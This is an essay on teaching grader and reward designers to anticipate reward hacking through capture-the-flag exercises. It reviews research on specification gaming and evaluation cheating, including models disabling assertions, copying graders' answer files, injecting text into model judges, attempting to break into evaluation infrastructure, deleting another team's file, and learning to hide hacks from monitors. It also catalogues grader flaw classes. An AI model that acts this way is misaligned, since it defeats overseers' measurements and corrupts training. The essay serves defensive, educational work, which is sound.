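# Teaching reward hacking through hands-on adversarial exercises

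## Reward hacking, capture the flag and the question of transfer

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when an AI system scores well on the written measure of a task without achieving the result its designer intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student who gets the right answers by copying someone else's homework but learns nothing. For AI agents, meaning models that work through tools such as a command line over many steps, Efroni (2026) defines it in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

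Computer security has faced a similar problem for decades. A program does whatever its code permits, and attackers look for things the code permits that its author never wanted. Security teachers prepare students for this by having them attack systems, most often in capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, where participants break into prepared systems and retrieve a hidden string as proof. People who write tasks and scores for AI systems could practise in much the same way. It is less clear whether they would then foresee more reward hacking, because breaking into a system prepared for an exercise is different from spotting a flaw in one's own grader.

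### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, is the first-hand account of the classic case. OpenAI was training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that brought it reward. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

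The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way up the track, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

The vocabulary for everything else fits this one case:

- The *environment* is a task together with the files, tools and grader that an AI system meets in training or evaluation. Here it is the game, with its boats, controls and points rule.
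- The *grader* turns an attempt at the task into a score. In CoastRunners it is code; elsewhere it may be another model, or a person.
- The *proxy score* is the score that the grader gives, in this case points for targets.
- The *true score* is how well the attempt achieves what the designer wanted, measured by something the agent cannot see. A stopwatch at the finish line would have done. A boat that never leaves its lagoon never stops the watch.
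- A *flaw* is a feature of the environment or grader that lets the proxy score rise without the true score. Here it was a cluster of reappearing targets that a boat could reach without going round the course.

The fault lay in the objective, not the learning algorithm. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can pursue a given objective should be pleased with a result like this. They add that a strong algorithm finds the lagoon, which a weak one might never do, so the weak one might race more or less properly. The same sloppy reward can therefore work tolerably for years and then fail when someone switches to a better algorithm.

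### How often current models do it

Ten years later, models still hack their rewards, at very different rates. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a benchmark of how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

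The order of models with similar scores in that table probably means little, because the 25 scenarios share 11 environments and the confidence intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, Faisal reports a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. A gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too large to be explained by that noise. The benchmark also counts behaviour other than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This fits the definition well enough, since the agent did free up space.

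A model's cheating rate can change a lot with the setting, so low rates among the best models don't show that the problem is nearly solved or that people who write environments can relax. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did when that cheat had succeeded. Even a low rate can be a problem in training, because a model may attempt the same task many times and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, so a hack that turns up once in a hundred attempts can become common.

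### What a flawed grader does to a test

A flawed grader reinforces the wrong behaviour during training. It also produces wrong scores in evaluations, and people use those scores to decide whether a model is capable, safe or worth buying.

The clearest account of this second kind of damage is Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They distinguish solution contamination, where the model obtains information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic scoring without fulfilling the task's purpose.

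To find cases of cheating, CAISI's staff built a language-model tool to search their old evaluation transcripts, then checked each successful cheat by hand. One case comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software. The agent is supposed to fix the bug, but the grader checks whether the code passes a set of unit tests, small automatic checks of what a program does. In one bug given to OpenAI's o4-mini, the program failed an assertion, a line that stops it when some condition does not hold. The model disabled the assertion, and CAISI counts this among the submissions that passed the tests without really fixing the bug.

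A second case comes from CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a server and prove it by causing a visible effect. One task called for a specially crafted request that would send the server into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so it counted the attempt as a success, although the model had shown no sign of being able to exploit the vulnerability.

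Hamin and Edelman report low rates of cheating. Each type appeared in between 0.1% and 0.3% of logs on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a benchmark of CTF puzzles, and the rate was 4.8% on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench. These are lower bounds, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Other evaluators have found larger effects. According to NIST's *Background*, Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked the site that hosted many of those benchmarks. Even a low rate of cheating skews comparisons between models, because it favours a model that takes the shortcut over one that sticks to the intended task.

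NIST also chose a definition that matters for teaching. A solution undermines the validity of a measurement if it departs from the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. On this view, a flaw is a property of the environment, so a person can look for one without a theory of what happens inside the model.

More recent testing suggests that evaluators can't simply wait for the problem to go away. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers tests in which models must find a flag in a simulated computer system within set rules. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat. In one case, staff had accidentally misconfigured a task, leaving no honest solution, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. Asking models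 afterwards was little help, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models cheat more. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and suspects that training methods matter more. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, whose work NIST summarises, gave models deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that the more capable ones generally cheated more. The tasks were different enough that both results could be right, and neither is much reason to leave loopholes in a grader.

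### Who has to see it coming

People who build training environments, reward models, rubrics and benchmarks all write things that models exploit. A reward model learns from human judgements to predict the score a person would give, and a rubric lists the criteria by which a person or a model marks an answer. In each case, the builder writes down a substitute for what they want and gives it to a system that will optimise the substitute.

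Reward hacking can happen even when designers are careful. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was being trained from human feedback to grasp an object. It instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that the person watching thought it had a grip. The designers had presumably never considered whether the camera angle was part of the reward. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the false assumptions behind such failures are mostly "details that simply never occurred to the designer", which is why advice to be careful achieves little.

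Benchmark designers can foresee some loopholes. In CAISI's transcripts, models working on SWE-bench Verified sometimes edited the test files in order to pass, but this never worked because the scoring system restores the original files before grading. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks, so a patient human reader might have found them first. The benchmark's developers later released an update to close loopholes of this kind.

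A task set's *hackable-task ratio* is the share of its tasks whose grader an agent can satisfy without doing the task. Task writers rarely know this ratio for their own sets. One way around this is to add *planted flaws*, which are flaws put in on purpose. Efroni does this to measure models, embedding hacks in a well-known benchmark of command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Exercises for people can use planted flaws too.

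### How capture the flag works

CTF began among hackers at the DEF CON conference in 1996 and has since spread to university courses and company events, according to *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges* (Švábenský, Čeleda and colleagues, 2020). Participants solve a challenge to obtain a string of text, called the flag, which they submit to a website for points.

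A very easy challenge might consist of the line `synt{purpx_gur_tenqre}` and the fact that flags begin with the word "flag". The brackets and underscores look untouched, so probably only the letters have changed. If "synt" stands for "flag", then s has replaced f, which is 13 places earlier in the alphabet, and the other three letters have also moved by 13. Shifting everything back gives `flag{check_the_grader}`. Real challenges are much harder, but solvers follow a similar routine of finding something the setter left fixed, guessing the rule behind it and testing the guess.

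This is the *jeopardy format*, named after the television quiz, in which participants choose among separate puzzles in categories such as cryptography, each worth a set number of points. Of 969 events that Švábenský and colleagues counted on the listing site CTFtime between 2012 and October 2020, 830 were jeopardy events and 120 used the *attack-defence format*. In attack-defence events, every team runs an identical copy of a computer network with vulnerable services. Teams repair their own copy while breaking into the others, and they also score for keeping their services available. Without that last rule, a team could secure a service by switching it off. The same problem arises in grading, because a grader that rejects every answer cannot be hacked but is useless. In a *build-break-fix* exercise, teams write a system to a specification, break one another's systems, and then repair their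 own.

A flag is itself a proxy score. It is meant to show that a player has broken the system, but a player can get one in other ways. CAISI found that GPT-5 solved three Cybench challenges, and o3 solved one, with the help of flags or walkthroughs they found online.

### Transfer

A CTF is meant to build familiarity with particular tools, but also *adversarial thinking*, the practice of examining a system for ways to make it do what its designer did not intend. Applied to a grader, this means reading the scoring code and looking for the laziest or strangest submission that would still get full marks.

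Somebody who can do this in the exercise may still fail to do it elsewhere. *Transfer* is the use of what a person learned in one setting in another. It ranges from near, when the settings are alike, to far, when they are very different. A participant who has learned to defeat one set of unit tests and then finds a flaw in a different set shows near transfer. If the same participant notices three months later that a rubric for medical advice rewards long answers over correct ones, that is far transfer, which is much closer to the skill an employer would be paying for.

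So neither the number of flags that participants collect nor their enthusiasm on the feedback form can show whether such an exercise works. A test that the exercise could fail is whether participants afterwards find more flaws in an environment they have not seen than similar people who did not take part, and find them before a model does. The environment must be new to them so that they cannot rely on remembering the planted flaws. Timing matters because a flaw that the author finds beforehand takes an afternoon to repair, while one that a model finds first may already have shaped its training or inflated a published score.

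## What people who write rewards and graders fail to foresee

It makes more sense to base exercises on flaws in graders that people use now than on cases like the boat race and the robot hand. Those cases are memorable because they are odd, and a syllabus of similar ones might prepare participants for little else. Two audits in 2026 looked for flaws in current graders on a large scale.

### Eight kinds of flaw

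Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, collected reported cases of reward hacking on benchmarks for AI agents, traced them to their causes and sorted the causes into eight classes. They illustrate each class with a published benchmark:

- *Isolation failure.* The agent and the grader share a workspace, so the agent's changes can reach the grader. SWE-bench Verified restores its original test files before scoring but leaves in place any new files that the agent has added, and some of these can change how the tests report their results.
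- *Answers shipped with the test.* The agent can reach the reference solution. One part of NetArena, a benchmark of network management, keeps all 5,000 of its questions in a public code repository with the answers beside them.
- *Remote code execution.* The grader runs something the agent wrote. In AgentBench's database tasks, the grader treats certain answers as program code and executes them, so an answer can alter the routine that checks answers.
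- *Prompt injection.* A language model acts as judge, and the agent's answer can pass for part of the judge's instructions. WebArena, a benchmark of web browsing, pastes the answer into those instructions with nothing to show where it starts and stops.
- *Weak string matching.* Many WebArena tasks check only whether the right word or number appears somewhere in the answer. An agent that lists enough possible answers will hit it.
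- *Gaps in the scoring logic.* The code checks something easier than what its author cared about. If a submission crashes the scoring function of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the benchmark records no score, and later steps don't treat a missing score as a failure.
- *Trusting untrusted output.* The grader relies on something the agent could have written. FrontierSWE, a software engineering benchmark, reads the final reward from a file in a folder that is open to the agent.
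- *Excessive permissions.* The agent has powers that the task doesn't require. AgentBench runs its database tasks with administrator rights and a route to the controls of the host machine, although the agent only has to answer questions about a database.

The classes overlap. Wang and colleagues use SWE-bench Verified as their example of isolation failure, but their results table lists it under trusting untrusted output. The label matters little if participants can find a flaw and explain it. The classes come from past incidents, so a flaw that no model has yet exploited in public may not fit any of them.

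### What the audits found

To look for these flaws at scale, Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a coding agent that reads a benchmark's source code, scans it for the eight classes and writes an exploit. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model in a real evaluation. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks were too varied for one exploit to cover.

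The total of 219 flaws is less informative than it seems, because most of them affect either one task or every task in a benchmark. Gaps in scoring logic were common and mostly had to be exploited one task at a time. Isolation failures, such as a shared folder, were fairly rare, but a single one could make a whole benchmark exploitable. Finding twenty scoring gaps therefore doesn't make a benchmark much safer if an isolation failure is missed.

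The other audit produced a much lower figure. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told the models to find shortcuts that would pass without doing the work. The models saw the task description but not the grader's code. A language model then judged the 4,848 passing attempts and classed 75% as hacks rather than honest solutions. By this count, 323 tasks, or 16%, were hackable. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms, although that check would not reveal hacks that the judge had classed as honest.

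Both audits included an 89-task version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. BenchJack got credit for nearly every task, while Zhong and colleagues' models hacked 13. The most likely reason is that BenchJack could read the grader. The share of tasks hacked therefore means little unless we also know what the attacker could see. For training designers, it is probably right to let the attacker see the code, since designers can read their own.

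Zhong and colleagues also found that the same tricks recur across tasks and that many tasks can be passed with any of several unrelated tricks. One task asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Agents passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process that looked like the display, or replacing the program that reports screen sizes, so blocking one of these tricks still left the others available.

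Wang and colleagues turned their classes of flaws into a checklist that people can use to check their own work. Its 30 yes-or-no questions fall into seven groups: isolation, handling of the agent's input, model judges, string matching, scoring logic, permissions and adversarial testing. Some items take minutes. One is to submit an empty response to every task, because any task that gives it more than zero has a flaw. Another is to go through everything the scorer reads and ask "what if the agent controlled this?" But the reported results all come from the automated auditor, so nobody yet knows how many more flaws a person finds with the list than without it.

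### Security faults and faults of specification

If nobody could tamper with a grader, it would take the agent's work and do exactly what its author wrote. Isolation failures, excessive permissions, running the agent's code and trusting the agent's files would no longer be problems. These are security faults, and people who have played capture-the-flag (CTF) games will recognise them, because many CTF puzzles are solved by making a program run your input or trust your file.

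Protecting the scoring code would still have left the CoastRunners boat in its lagoon, because the agent never touched that code. Neither did GPT-4o when it flooded the server in CVE-Bench. These are specification faults, in which the grader works as written but the author wrote the wrong thing. Weak string matching and gaps in scoring logic are also specification faults. It is much less clear that CTF practice helps with them. A CTF player knows that the setter left a way in, and the flag confirms when they have found it. To notice that "the server stopped responding" is a poor substitute for "the agent exploited this vulnerability", a person has to know what the task was for.

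Two classes are hard to categorize. Leaked answers are a security fault when the file sits in the agent's workspace, but NetArena's answers were public, so isolating the grader would not have hidden them. Prompt injection resembles an ordinary attack on a program that runs its input, except that a programmer can stop a grader from executing an answer, while a judge has to read the answer to mark it.

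The BenchJack audit is weighted towards security. Its goal was the highest possible score for no work, which favours flaws that can be exploited on every task at once, and those are mostly security faults. Of the 30 questions in the checklist, 15 cover isolation, input handling and permissions, and only three cover scoring logic. The audit would probably have missed the CVE-Bench case, because an empty response would have scored zero there and the agent was supposed to bring the server down, only by a different route.

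Both kinds surprise researchers at the frontier. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. They distinguish systems that gamed their training signal from systems that broke environment limits the developers had thought firm, which is close to the division here. They chose the accounts for being surprising, so the collection can't show which kind is more common.

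The division affects what each group should be taught. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, drew on input from 18 people who build or use training environments. Those people ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that a grader takes "many many iterations" to become resistant. Building an environment is mostly engineering, but another founder said that writing the tasks depends more on domain knowledge and prompting skill than on machine-learning skill. An accountant who writes spreadsheet tasks may have no say over file permissions, so an exercise full of security faults would be mostly irrelevant to their work.

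### What designers miss when left to themselves

The audits show what got through, but not what the people writing the rewards and graders were thinking. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports an older experiment in which people talked aloud as they wrote rewards. The 30 participants, mostly PhD students, had experience of reinforcement learning, and each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

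Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that did not encode the task, meaning that an agent which maximised it would not do what the participant wanted. Most of these rewards seemed to work in easy conditions. Of the 30 rewards, 25 worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

One participant gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for having one of the two problems and −0.05 for having both. With food and water nine steps apart, the best policy was to stand at the water, hungry, for the whole episode. By a rough calculation, a meal adds about 5 points, because the agent earns an extra 0.5 a step until thirst returns, which takes ten steps on average. But the agent then walks back hungry and thirsty, earning −0.05 a step instead of the 0.5 it would earn by standing at the water. Over nine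 steps it loses about 5 points, which cancels the gain from eating, and on most trips it would get thirsty before it reached the food. When food and water are three steps apart, the agent loses less than 2 points on the walk back, so it goes to eat.

The same participant said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. The participant still submitted a reward that broke this principle.

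Booth and colleagues attribute most of these failures to participants' habit of setting reward values by ranking how good each state was. 83% of participants did this, while only 30% mentioned how reward adds up over time. Participants also fitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier dropped a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm than the one they submitted.

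Fewer people now tune such numbers by hand. In a survey of 24 practitioners that accompanied the experiment, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Since then, language models have taken over much of that work for simulated robots, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), their rewards typically far surpass human ones. But people still choose the score used to pick the best reward, and that score can be flawed too. On two tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark of simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling. Two of the researchers rated the videos and found all nine unnatural. A simple script that made the robot hop along facing backwards scored about as high.

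The gridworld experiment was small, covered a single toy problem and included seven undergraduates, so I don't expect the 53% figure to hold elsewhere, though the habit probably does carry over. Someone who writes a rubric that gives a point for every relevant fact ranks each sentence sensibly but forgets that a longer answer collects more points.

A more recent study, *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed 87 college educators who built 214 chatbots during an online course on AI. The educators wrote each bot's instructions in plain language, tried it out and could then release it, and 36 bots reached students, instructors or staff. Unlike Booth and colleagues, the researchers had a record of what happened after release, because the platform stored every conversation. They could therefore compare what the builders had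 tried with what users did.

Builders had already tried 91% of the combinations of a bot and an ordinary use that later turned up. Users also produced 23 combinations of a bot and an adversarial use, such as fishing for answers or getting the bot to ghostwrite, and builders had tried six of those (26%). Many builders had foreseen the danger in a general way, since 92% of the failures in which a bot wrongly gave answers involved a bot whose instructions already told it not to. But users fished for answers on eight bots, and builders had tested only two of them for that.

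Bots whose builders held more test conversations failed about as often as the others, although with 36 bots the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Xiao and colleagues suggest that experts testing their own bots naturally act like the cooperative students they teach for. The study took no measurements before the course, so it can't show whether the course improved anything, and a percentage based on only 23 combinations is imprecise. The study also observed people looking for shortcuts, not a training algorithm.

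### An optimiser is not an attacker

Security courses teach students to think about an opponent who picks a target, weighs the effort and the risk of getting caught, and may give up and go elsewhere. Reinforcement learning has no such opponent, and it can produce behaviour that no attacker would bother to plan.

Even agents that reason in words seldom describe their exploits as attacks, and an exploit can be a shortcut that a hurried person might take without a second thought. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models, the newest from late 2025, ordinary data and programming tasks with instructions that did not mention cheating. The models' exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, often about efficiency or time. In one task, the agent had to search a large service log for certain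 records, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 finished in two steps by listing the folder, finding the grader's file of precomputed answers and copying them.

The two audits have a limitation for teaching here, because BenchJack and the models in the 16% audit were told to hack. The audits therefore measured what a determined opponent can do, which is a broader question than what an optimiser will do and has a more stable answer.

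Reward hacking is hard to foresee partly because the optimiser changes as it trains. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which small language models learned to solve programming problems whose graders had one of two loopholes, and noted the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. A model that hacked more before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. The timing depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem, and it varied even between repeated runs of the same recipe. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that reinforcement learning on reasoning increased gaming by between 32% and 170%. A designer who tests a grader on the current model and sees no hacking therefore learns rather little about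 what that model will do after a few hundred more training steps.

Much of what security teaches still applies. It is right to keep the grader out of the agent's reach, grant only the permissions the task needs, and distrust any file the agent could have written, whatever the reason for the agent's behavior. Fixing a kind of flaw instead of a single instance also makes sense against either opponent.

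Asking why anyone would do something can help predict a burglar's behaviour, but it is useless for predicting what a search process will do. Deterrence is risky as well. An attacker who fears detection may stay away, but Deng and colleagues warn that when a training signal penalises the hacks a monitor catches, the model may learn to hide its hacking from the monitor. Keeping the grader secret is also less effective than it would be against a person, because a system that gets a score for each of thousands of attempts can adapt to a grader it has never read, just as the boat's agent did not need the source code.

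### Four skills to teach

Participants first need to learn how to list a grader's possible flaws before any model has touched it. For security faults, they can trace each thing the scorer reads and ask who could have changed it. For example, KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics chips, divides the running time of a reference program by that of the submission. Slowing down the reference therefore works just as well as faking a fast submission, which is the approach most people would think of. On one task, Zhong and colleagues saw the idea of slowing the reference in none of 49 attempts by models that could not read the grader, and in two attempts by models that could. For faults of specification, participants have to work from the purpose of the task and describe a submission that would get full marks but anger the client. Here, teachers can also follow Xiao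 and colleagues' advice to take the categories to test from what past users did, because people given only a general instruction to test broadly keep testing what they already had in mind.

A long list of flaws is not much use unless people can also predict which ones a model will exploit. One good clue is how much work the honest solution takes. When Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits, a typical honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and all 13 models hacked more, including two that had not hacked at all on the easier versions. The most common exploits in that benchmark were skipping or faking required steps (31%) and using leaked information (24%), neither of which takes much ingenuity. Participants should probably rank flaws or assign them probabilities, but not try to predict when hacking will start. Even with five real training runs of the same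 recipe, Deng and colleagues' estimate of the typical onset was off by about 24%, compared with 11% for the simulator they built for the purpose.

Participants also need to recognise a hack in a transcript, where the agent rarely admits to it. They should expect talk of saving time or producing a valid submission, and in about a quarter of Thaman's cases no stated reason. A correct final answer doesn't rule out a hack, since o3's copied records were correct. Practice material should include honest solutions, or people will learn to call everything a hack. It should also include more than the agent's visible behaviour. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters' judgments of whether a robot had completed its task correlated well with the benchmark's score for simple arm movements (0.78) but poorly for humanoids (0.26). One simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's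 itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, a force that would cause severe pain but that a viewer can't see on video.

The last skill is to repair the grader without blocking honest solutions. A repair can fail by leaving the grader exploitable or by rejecting legitimate work. When Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch their ten benchmarks, nearly all of the original exploits stopped working, but a new audit found ways around most of the patches, and only four benchmarks ended up with less than half their former hack rate. The others had flaws in their basic layout that a patch could not fix, such as an agent and grader running in the same process. Zhong and colleagues, who automated the cycle of attack and repair, checked each KernelBench repair against a single reference solution. The repairs banned a legitimate way of compiling custom code, and the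 check missed this because the reference never used it. Still, Thaman's tighter file access and stricter checks cut exploits from 6.5% of runs to 0.8% and barely changed the success rate, which went from 83.2% to 82.8%. A participant's repair should therefore be tested against the old attack, a fresh one, and several honest solutions written in different ways, including some that the participant would never have written.

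## What capture-the-flag exercises have been shown to teach

Studies of capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises fairly consistently find that students enjoy them. There is much less evidence that students learn from them, and researchers have rarely tested whether players get better at finding flaws in systems they have not seen. CTFs may well teach this skill, but most studies have either measured something else or used methods that could give good results even if nobody had learned anything.

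In *Beyond the Flag*, Le, Dinh and colleagues (2025) propose a way of using CTFs in schools and write that the question is no longer whether CTFs are effective but how to run them well. The results they cite might persuade a school that wants more students to choose security, but they are little evidence of how well those students can find a flaw. They include a 77.4% satisfaction rate for a collaborative scavenger hunt and a rise in the share of girls and women who intended to pursue a career in security. The paper also cites the claim that people retain 20% of what they hear or read but up to 90% of what they do. These round numbers circulate widely in education, but no known experiment supports them.

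### Four measures of learning

Studies of these exercises use four main kinds of outcome. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. *Enjoyment.* Participants say whether they liked the exercise or would do it again.
2. *Self-rated skill.* Participants say how much they learned or how good they are.
3. *Test scores.* Participants answer questions or solve problems on the material that the exercise covered.
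4. *Performance on new tasks.* Participants use what they learned on something the exercise did not contain.

After an exercise on flawed graders, participants show transfer by finding the flaw in a grader they have never seen, not by saying the exercise was fun, saying they can now spot a reward hack, or correctly naming eight kinds of flaw.

Enjoyment matters because people tend to leave exercises they hate, but students can enjoy an exercise more without learning more from it. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a randomised trial of an exercise for junior security analysts, run on a cyber range (a simulated network for practice). Researchers assigned 144 students to either the existing exercise or a redesign with more feedback, support and competition. Students in the redesigned version had a better experience and finished sooner, but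 they knew no more at the end than the other group. The time saved was a benefit, but a satisfaction survey alone could have led the organisers to think that students had also learned more.

Even with a strong measure, a study needs a comparison group and a delayed test. Scores can rise between two tests because people have seen similar questions before, and a test on the same afternoon as the training can't show what they will remember a month later. Both problems are common in related research. *Cyber Security Educational Games for Children* (2025) found that only five of 57 experiments had a control group. Among the 23 experiments with reported timing for the final test, participants took it on the same day in 14 and within a week in five more.

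### Three days of repeated measurements

*Effectiveness of CTF education* (Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes an attempt to track learning during a CTF. Researchers at The Hague University of Applied Sciences ran a three-day jeopardy competition for schools across the Netherlands, then repeated it with computer science students at another Dutch university.

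Each day had one quiz question and one practical challenge in each of six subjects. In digital forensics, for example, players on the first day identified files by their signatures, the bytes at the start of a file that show its type. On the second day they identified the file system on a copy of a disk, and on the third they used both skills to recover files from a damaged disk. Players also earned points in the game for rating their own skill, saying what they had learned and giving feedback on the tasks. The study measured enjoyment, self-ratings and test scores, but it had no separate task after the event to show whether players could use what they had learned.

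Meinsma and colleagues found no clear evidence that players improved. Players solved more challenges on the first day than on the third. Only two players did better on day three than on day two, and neither had improved between days one and two.

Players used more than 100 accounts in the two events, but only 17 players in the first and 19 in the second agreed to let the researchers use their data. Many of them skipped questions, even though answering earned points. The researchers therefore compared the players' records by eye and calculated no statistics.

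With only 17 players, even a formal comparison of two days could easily miss a moderate but useful improvement. By a rough calculation, the average gain would have to be about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the individual gains for the comparison to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance.

The tasks also changed from day to day, a problem that more players would not have fixed. Recovering files from a damaged disk is probably harder than recognising a file type, so a player could learn steadily and still solve fewer tasks. Players may also have become tired or lost interest. The organisers could have distinguished between these explanations by giving half the players the third day's tasks on the first day.

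Although the sample was small, it gives good reason to distrust self-ratings. Some players who called themselves average did better than others who called themselves experienced, and two players who solved many of the tasks said it was their first CTF. When the researchers asked what players had learned on the first day, 12 of the 19 who answered said a little or a lot, and three said nothing. One of those three solved every task in the competition and another could not solve some of them, so the first may have found the tasks too easy and the second too hard.

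The flags were also hard to interpret, because several people may have shared an account and a correct flag did not show whether the player already knew the method, learned it during the event or guessed. Meinsma and colleagues conclude that a jeopardy CTF measures much the same thing as a written exam, and that organisers still have to talk to players or read their explanations to find out whether anyone learned.

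### CTF puzzles as homework

In a university course, researchers can compare the flags students capture with their other marks. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) describes an introductory security course in Singapore that used two CTFs as individual homework. The CTFs had 8 and 15 challenges, and students had more than three weeks for each CTF. Of the 120 students on the course, 37 joined the study.

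Students who did well in the CTFs tended to do well elsewhere in the course, but the relationship was modest. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two scores rank students identically, total CTF scores correlated at 0.31 with marks for the rest of the course, or 0.50 if optional bonus challenges were included. The midterm and final exam correlated at 0.89. One reason the CTF correlations were lower is that CTF scores bunched at the top, with the median student getting full marks before bonuses. Students who submitted more wrong flags tended to do worse in the midterm (−0.47).

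A correlation of this kind suggests that the CTFs measured some of the same ability as the exam. It doesn't show that the CTFs taught that ability, because a student who was already good at the subject would do well in both.

Some students also got flags without solving the challenges. The server logs contained 11 cases in which students submitted a correct flag without downloading a file they needed to find it. In seven other cases, students submitted a correct flag within 53 seconds of the previous one, although the instructors estimated that even an expert would need 75 seconds. Three students eventually admitted to using classmates' flags. The grader checked only for the right string, so it accepted copied flags. One student wrote in the feedback survey that ordinary homework is "little harder to simply copy".

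Flags may be better evidence of understanding when students can't share them. Vykopal and colleagues cite a study by Chothia and Novakovic in which students' ability to get flags correlated highly with their marks for written answers about the same challenges. So a flag can be a reasonable sign that a student understood a particular challenge, though it doesn't show what they could do with a different one.

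In the Singapore survey, 13 of the 16 students who responded said they would choose CTFs over normal assignments in future. The other 21 participants did not respond and may have liked the games less. Vykopal and colleagues recommend replacing traditional homework with CTFs. The case for this is fairly good if the aim is to save marking time and give students practical work they enjoy. But they did not compare their course with one that used ordinary homework, so the study can't show which teaches more.

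### The novelty effect

*Gamified Cybersecurity Initiatives* (Gwenhure and Nam, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of gamified security training, which adds points, badges or leaderboards to ordinary instruction. Most of the courses taught employees or students to recognise phishing emails, protect passwords or handle data safely, so they were much less demanding than a typical CTF.

All 12 studies reported good results, and Gwenhure and Nam conclude that gamified training outperformed the alternatives, but the studies' designs don't support such a firm conclusion. Only three had a control group, and two had no control group and no test before or after the training. One of those two reported better engagement and retention after a five-minute session.

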